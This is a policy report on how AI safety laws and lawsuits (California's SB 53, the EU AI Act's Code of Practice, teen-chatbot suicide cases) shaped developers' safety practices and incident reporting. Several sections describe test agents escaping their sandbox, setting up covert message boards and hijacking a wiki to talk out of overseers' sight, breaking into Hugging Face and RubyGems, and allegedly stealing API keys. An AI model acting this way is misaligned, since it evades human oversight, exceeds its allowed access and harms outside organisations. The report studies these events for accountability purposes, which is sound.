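The disputes Gallagher describes show how much vague wording can protect a developer. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. She argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for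 models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. If a court agreed with them, OpenAI would have broken its framework and therefore SB 53.

The dispute over Google is about when a model counts as new. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had also run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its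 own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

xAI had made a more specific promise, so outsiders could easily check it. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. The release came four months before SB 53 took effect, so the state could not have punished it under the act. Still, it was a cheap lesson for other developers' lawyers about putting a number in a framework.

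Gallagher wrote in 2026 that no one was making the companies follow their own rules. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued a frontier developer over safety that November, he relied mainly on older laws.

### The Hugging Face hack and the lawsuits against OpenAI

The case arose from OpenAI's tests of how well an unreleased research model could hack. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that block such behaviour in its public products, and the agents running on the model were supposed to have no access to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the sequence that one plaintiff alleges, largely on the basis of technical reports by OpenAI and METR:

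- **By 26 May:** Agents use a flaw in an internal software tool to reach the internet, having already turned the tool into a covert message board.
- **26 June:** They take administrator control of the tool.
- **5 July:** OpenAI takes the tool offline, and it resumes the tests two days later.
- **10 and 11 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face with leaked credentials and a malicious dataset, and gain high-level access to several of its server clusters in under 13 hours.

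About 700 agents took part. According to Bonta, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over unlawful business practices that have injured them. The injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the hack. It is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. A California law that took effect in January 2026 may help LASST, because it bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

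By early August, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the hack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give him the details.

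OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI would continue to work with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both suits were still at an early stage at the start of December.

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws offer him more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He may still be able to use a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful practices in an unfair competition claim, since the act does not limit remedies under existing law.

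It is also unclear whether the hack was a critical safety incident, which OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days. Three of the four definitions require death, bodily injury or a realised catastrophe, and none of these has been reported. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The covert message board might fit, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking rather than trying to provoke deception. The public cannot see whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act exempts these reports from public records requests. The first annual summary of reports, which will not name companies, is due from January 2027.

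OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the hack. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in August the company described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and on model weights, and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. OpenAI described these changes before Bonta announced his investigation and before either suit, but after other attorneys general had begun to prepare for legal action. It also had ample reason to make them without any legal threat, since its own agents had taken over some of its internal systems. SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when OpenAI disclosed the hack, so the law's disclosure rules were evidently not enough to prevent it.

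Bonta could also enforce the binding agreement that OpenAI signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement contains security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. A developer has less room to weaken such a promise because it must negotiate the wording with the official who will enforce it.

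State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, responded to the hack by asking for another voluntary commitment. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September he and two legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact. The three legislators evidently did not expect the existing disclosure laws alone to prevent another such incident.

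### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of federal preemption

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, the act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Now that a second state has a similar law, assuming that these duties will disappear is riskier for a developer, but the industry also has a stronger case for one federal rule.

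Congress could still remove both. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws but, as Gallagher points out, did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Under that plan, publishing a framework would have become voluntary again. The draft bill that House members released in June would have replaced the state duties with a federal one, so a developer might have kept much the same framework but answered to a different enforcer. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed preemption since before SB 53 took effect. In the statement *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, he noted that he had joined 36 attorneys general in urging Congress not to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

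Court challenges add to the uncertainty. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets. Sokhansanj adds that companies could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws. A district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI had appealed by July 2026, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but the forced-speech argument could apply to any compulsory framework.

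There is little sign that this uncertainty discouraged developers from complying. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in the same month that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted training-data summaries, a requirement xAI was fighting in court. In the models, developers take less care when a law may never apply, but SB 53 already applied, and publishing a document that mostly describes existing practice takes little effort. The political climate more visibly affected Anthropic's voluntary policy, which contained the more demanding promises.

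## The EU Code of Practice: who signed, who refused and why

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for all developers of the most capable models, whereas California lets each developer write the framework that binds it. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the EU duties. Developers that do not sign have the same duties but must find their own way to show that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty.

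### What the act requires and what the Code adds

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other things. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The AI Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

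Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few whose models have systemic risk. That chapter, which is easiest to read in Alexander Zacherl's unofficial online edition, follows much the same outline as the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. A signatory agrees to:

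- write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- assess at least four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- test each model, normally with help from outside evaluators;
- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds it;
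- protect the model's weights from theft;
- send the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable;
- monitor the model after release and report serious incidents by set deadlines.

Developers still define their own risk levels, as they do under SB 53, but a regulator sees their reasoning. The public often doesn't, because signatories need to publish summaries only when doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

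In return, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by showing compliance in other ways. Its *General FAQ* adds that they benefit from "increased trust". The Commission also said that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code, which gives them some influence over its interpretation.

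The Commission has approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, but the Code is not a safe harbour, because a court could still decide that the Act requires more.

### What the companies said

The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google and xAI both had complaints when they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic were more positive.

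| Developer | What it signed | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three chapters | Signing reflected its commitment to "capable, accessible, and secure AI models for Europeans" |
| Anthropic | All three chapters | The Code "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability" |
| Google | All three chapters | The act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI" |
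| xAI | Safety and Security only | Other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright rules were "clearly over-reach" |
| Meta | Nothing | The Code introduced "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

The full signatories already had frameworks like the one the Code asks for, so the safety chapter required less new work from them than from a company starting from nothing. Anthropic had hoped that lawmakers would borrow from its policy, so its signing also fits norm-shaping. Google's position is closer to the theory that firms will accept a clear rule even if it is stricter than they would like.

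xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected mainly to the copyright rules. Signing gave it some legal certainty about systemic risk, but it must show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. The signature is poor evidence of caution, because a few weeks later xAI released the coding model that scored far above the company's own limit on the MASK honesty test.

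The quality of a company's existing policy also does not explain who signed. In July 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, gave Anthropic 35 percent and OpenAI 33 percent. Meta got 22 percent, slightly more than Google DeepMind (20 percent) and xAI (18 percent).

### Whether Meta was better off outside

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He did not say which provisions he found uncertain, but his complaint could reasonably rest on how the Code relates to the act. The Code is more detailed than the act, and the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code. If a signatory misses a deadline that appears only in the Code, it is unclear whether it has broken the law, a problem that a company avoids by not signing.

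A developer that doesn't sign the Code cannot be sure what the Commission will accept instead. On the day of Kaplan's post, the Commission published guidelines on how it would interpret the act. It suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission could therefore still measure Meta against the Code even though Meta refused to sign it.

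Meta may not have escaped the Code's broader list of risks by refusing to sign. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the same four risks, along with threats to fundamental rights, as dangers that the act itself requires providers to address. Both Meta and the signatories can dispute this reading in court.

Meta probably had less legal certainty outside the Code but more freedom to argue that its existing practice was enough. It may also have hoped that the rules would change. More than 40 large European companies had just asked the EU to delay the act, and Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The EU amended the act in June 2026, delaying the rules on high-risk systems but keeping the dates for general-purpose models.

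Meta may also have refused because some of the Code's measures would have been harder for it to follow than for OpenAI. Meta had released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, and developers that do this can't easily monitor how people use a model or stop them from removing its safeguards. But the French developer Mistral, which also releases model weights, signed the Code.

Meta had already responded to European law by keeping some products out of the EU. In 2024 it withheld its models that handle images as well as text, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, although its main concern then was data protection. Withholding a product from the EU does not make it safer for people elsewhere.

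There is little sign that refusing the Code made Meta's safety practice worse. Meta's framework of February 2025, published before the Code was finished, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it said it had followed an updated framework and had also tested for loss of control, though this is Meta's own account of its tests. California may have had more to do with the change than the EU, because the state's SB 53, which makes large developers address loss of control, had taken effect three months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, but AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

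### When an incident is "serious"

The duty to report serious incidents is a more direct test of how vague law affects disclosure. Article 55 of the act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October 2026 analysis from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), explains why it is hard to tell which incidents count.

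The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI *systems*, meaning products built for particular uses. They added the chapter on general-purpose *models* after the release of ChatGPT and never adapted the definition. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers may do none of the four things on the list, unless a break-in counts as harm to property.

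| Point in dispute | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to property | Only damage to physical objects counts | A serious cybersecurity breach counts too |
| The model's role | The model has to be the target of the attack | The model can be the attacker |
| Unreleased models | The act covers only models on the EU market | A report must cover every model with a significant role, as long as one of them is on the market |

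LawAI favours the broad reading in each case. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "(self-)exfiltration", in which somebody copies a model's weights out of a secure environment or the model does so itself. This example implies that a model can cause a breach itself. The Code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model led to, directly or indirectly. However, neither document binds a court, and neither explains how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

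The Code adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. Companies that haven't signed only have to report "without undue delay".

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. An internal model that the company did not intend to release caused most of the damage, so on the narrow reading the act might not have applied. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, a day before the break-in. LawAI thinks the released model's involvement is the more natural reason the incident fell under the act.

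### Why OpenAI may not have reported the RubyGems incident

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download Ruby code packages. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing uploaded large numbers of packages to it. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May, and the organisation that runs it removed more than 500 malicious files. The public did not learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible until independent researchers published their findings in September. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers put the number of packages at about 2,000 and alleged that the agents tried to steal API keys, the codes that give software access to online services.

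OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

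LawAI suggests doubt about the definition may partly explain this. On the narrow reading, OpenAI had nothing to report, since nobody was hurt and no equipment broke. If the agents ran only on unreleased models, it could also have argued that the act did not apply. Euractiv likewise infers that OpenAI may have interpreted its reporting duty narrowly, because the one incident it was known to have promptly reported looked like the worst.

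There are other explanations. OpenAI may not have known at the time that its agents were behind the uploads, and the public record does not show when it found out. It may also have believed its own account, and so the incident might have seemed too minor to report on either reading. Or it may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. The lack of fines before August 2026 is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack in the same period.

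The pattern is less clear in another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this either. But according to Fortune, the Commission had told journalists on 7 September that it had received a report, without saying when it received it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it was unclear which rule OpenAI thought it was following. If OpenAI reported the incident voluntarily, it was not applying the narrow reading consistently, but if it did so only after the story came out, publicity probably mattered more than the definition.

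A company hedging against legal uncertainty would have reported the RubyGems incident even if it doubted that it had to. Filing a form takes little effort, and the Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a report can lead to further questions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two LawAI researchers, warns that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. The paper is about US state laws, but the same incentive exists in the EU whenever a company can plausibly argue that an incident falls below the threshold. In the RubyGems case, legal doubt seems more likely to have reduced disclosure than increased it, though OpenAI's reasons are not public.

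On 16 September, five days after the researchers' findings came out, OpenAI disclosed more cases of misaligned behaviour and announced a new voluntary framework for reporting such incidents faster. The framework could be a response to the Commission, which had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously, or to newspapers, which were covering one incident after another. LawAI notes that a company can change its mind about how open to be.

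LawAI would prefer the AI Office to amend its guidelines to clearly cover attacks by models and some near misses. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. California's governor has ordered officials to propose a wider definition of reportable incidents, and LawAI recommends that it list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers can identify such events more easily than they can judge whether an incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", as SB 53 now requires.

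### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had few formal tools to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in their first year. It planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Detailed rules on evaluations and fining procedures followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

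The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the requests showed the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or met its three chapters in another way. This makes the Code look less optional than its name suggests and supports the view that Meta did not gain much by refusing to sign.

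The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had signed the code. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents about break-ins by their agents, at Hugging Face and at three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

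Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing on models before release. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but the act does not address what happens when a model in a laboratory test reaches the real world by accident. A developer with a strong case on this point could refuse to change anything until a court ruled. Both companies had nonetheless handed over documents before they had to, perhaps because cooperating was cheaper than arguing the point in court.

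The AI Office's limited capacity adds to the doubt about enforcement. Before the new powers took effect, the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, roughly as many people as the FTC once had working on privacy. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those claims and to use the full range of penalties.

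None of the main developers had changed position by December 2026. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, with xAI still listed separately for the safety chapter. Some small firms on an earlier list, such as Accexible, no longer appeared. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and that formal investigations could open that month. An investigation would require the Commission to take a position on whether the act covers models that escape during testing. If the Commission then fined either company, that company could ask the EU's courts to decide the question.

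## Lawsuits over harm to young chatbot users and the safety features that followed

US law left open whether a chatbot's maker is liable when a user is harmed, a more basic uncertainty than the one over which incidents developers had to report under the EU's AI Act. Families began suing in October 2024, and over the next fifteen months Character.AI and OpenAI added parental controls, new responses to users in crisis, and limits on what minors could do. Of the cases in this report, this one most directly tests whether developers add safety features to hedge against legal risk, because both companies acted before any final court ruling that they were liable. But journalists, senators and regulators were pressing for similar features at the same time.

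### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He mostly chose characters from *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the chatbots. This account comes from his mother's complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept as true at that stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

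His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective, that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn parents, and that its chatbots deceived users by insisting they were real people. In May 2025 the court let nearly all her claims go ahead.

The claims against Google matter because Google could afford to pay damages. According to the complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot that Character.AI's two founders had built there, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and launched Character.AI, and in 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's technology and rehired them. In Shavell's model, firms with few assets have less reason to fear liability. This fits the start-up's release of the kind of chatbot Google had held back, though Google also had more of a reputation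 to protect. The court ruled that Google might be liable both for supplying a component and for knowingly helping Character.AI, so a large company may not escape liability by leaving the launch to a small one.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant, answered his questions about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. It also alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, because of competition from Google and others. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

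### Product, platform or speech

If a chatbot is a product, an injured user has to prove that it was defective but not that the company was careless. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. The Florida court separated the app's design from its content, so Garcia could sue over missing age checks and characters programmed to stutter like people, but not over ideas the characters expressed. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman writes on his blog that this distinction is nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argues that a lack of age checks cannot make an app defective, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. A month after his post, the Supreme Court weakened that argument by letting Texas require age checks on pornographic websites.

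California courts have not settled whether an online platform's features are products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for content that others provide. It seems a poor fit for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies. A developer could respond that the replies depend on users' prompts, and Character.AI's users also create many of its characters. The defendants in Garcia's case relied mainly on free speech and on the argument that the app was a service rather than a product.

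Social media companies have relied on Section 230 more heavily, with limited success. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. In the first, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million. A federal court in New York, however, dismissed claims about addictive design because state law required a physical injury (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*), though that requirement would not help the defendant in a suicide case.

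Character.AI also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbots' words. The Florida court accepted that the company could assert this right for them, but at that early stage it was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The free speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train a model. The case settled before any appeals court ruled on the question.

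A family must also prove that the chatbot caused the death. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act. OpenAI relies on this point in its defence against the Raines. In a November 2025 filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents' lawyers quote from the same chats. Few suicide cases have such a complete record, but the chats cannot establish what he would have done without ChatGPT.

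Neither case had resolved these questions by autumn 2026. In January, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case, and the court dismissed it but left 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The defendants also agreed to settle four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

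In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The pause also put OpenAI's challenges to the complaints on hold, which delayed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Lawyers expected four more suits to join the group in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

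### What changed and when

The product changes below carry the dates of the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Lawsuits and rulings | Other pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues (22nd) | National press coverage | Character.AI announces stricter models for minors and a reminder after an hour's use (22nd) |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI (9th) | | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls (12th) |
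| March 2025 | | | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports |
| May 2025 | Garcia's main claims survive (21st) | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue (26th) | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules (14th); 44 attorneys general write to AI companies (25th) | OpenAI describes planned safeguards for users in crisis (26th) |
| September 2025 | | The FTC demands information from seven companies (11th); Senate hearing (16th) | OpenAI promises parental controls (2nd), announces age prediction (16th) and launches the controls (29th) |
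| October 2025 | | Newsom signs a chatbot law (13th); senators propose banning AI companions for minors (28th) | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s (29th) |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI (6th) | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | California's chatbot law takes effect | OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction |

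Several changes came within days of a lawsuit, and two announcements came on the same day as a lawsuit. No company can build a new model for minors in a day, so at least some of the work must have started earlier. OpenAI had already said on 4 August 2025 that it would get better at detecting distress and remind users to take breaks. The lawsuits may therefore have affected when the companies announced their plans more than whether they had plans at all.

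The changes OpenAI made in the following weeks are better evidence that the Raines' lawsuit mattered. The family had asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly outside audits. By the end of September OpenAI had introduced parental controls that included alerts, and it later began to estimate users' ages, which is weaker than verifying them. Its announcements that autumn did not include the audits.

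OpenAI also took a legal risk by making these changes. In California, plaintiffs normally cannot use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court ruled in 1974 that this protection does not cover strict product liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines' lawyers may be able to show a jury the controls that OpenAI added after Adam's death. They could also quote OpenAI's post of 26 August, which admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI accepted these risks, perhaps because doing nothing would have looked worse to a future jury or to parents.

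The Florida ruling is a cleaner test, because it made liability more likely and little else happened that month. No comparable set of safeguards followed. That summer Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he wanted its content filters to be less overbearing. The company banned open-ended chat five months after the ruling and attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. Character.AI had good reason not to name the lawsuits it was facing as a motive, but the timing fits its explanation.

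### Press, politics and new state laws

Meta's conduct suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce similar changes. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Meta was not then facing a prominent lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbots. But it was fighting many suits over social media, so its lawyers would have known about the risk even without the Raines' suit.

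Some of OpenAI's announcements look more like forestalling than hedging. It announced age prediction on the day that Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. Garcia (2025) criticised features such as chatbot memory, which she said built a psychiatric profile of children. A company that expected such testimony had an obvious reason to announce a safety feature, even if it faced no lawsuit.

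State law explains less of what Character.AI did. SB 243, which Newsom signed in October, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets injured users sue. On the same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept minors off many of these chatbots. Character.AI's ban went far beyond SB 243 and came after the veto, though only a day after senators proposed a similar national ban.

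The lawsuits probably made the companies act faster, but politicians and the press seem to have done more to direct their attention to children. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), only two of the first eight cases in the California group involved minors. The other six concerned adults, whom parental controls don't protect. If OpenAI had been thinking only about damages, it should have worried about both groups, yet in October 2025 Altman said the company planned to relax some restrictions for adults. OpenAI did improve its crisis responses for users of all ages, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that few people still used it.

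If companies added safeguards to hedge against legal uncertainty, they should also have added them before anyone sued, when the law was at least as uncertain. Character.AI launched in 2022, and its app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. ChatGPT was available for nearly three years before it had parental controls. Legal uncertainty alone seems to have had little effect, and companies did much more once a named victim's grieving family took them to court. This fits the economic models, in which a firm takes less care when it thinks it may never be liable.

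### Why rare catastrophes create less legal pressure

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people a week. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, some would die by suicide, and some of their families would read the chats and consult a lawyer. OpenAI can also use this volume of conversations to check whether a new safeguard works.

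Lawyers can reuse what they learn from one such case in the next. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia, went on to help bring the seven November 2025 suits covered in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Modest awards can also add up across many cases. Meta and YouTube could easily pay the $6 million verdict of March 2026, but about 1,600 plaintiffs have brought similar social media claims in California, and the same award for each would total $9.6 billion.

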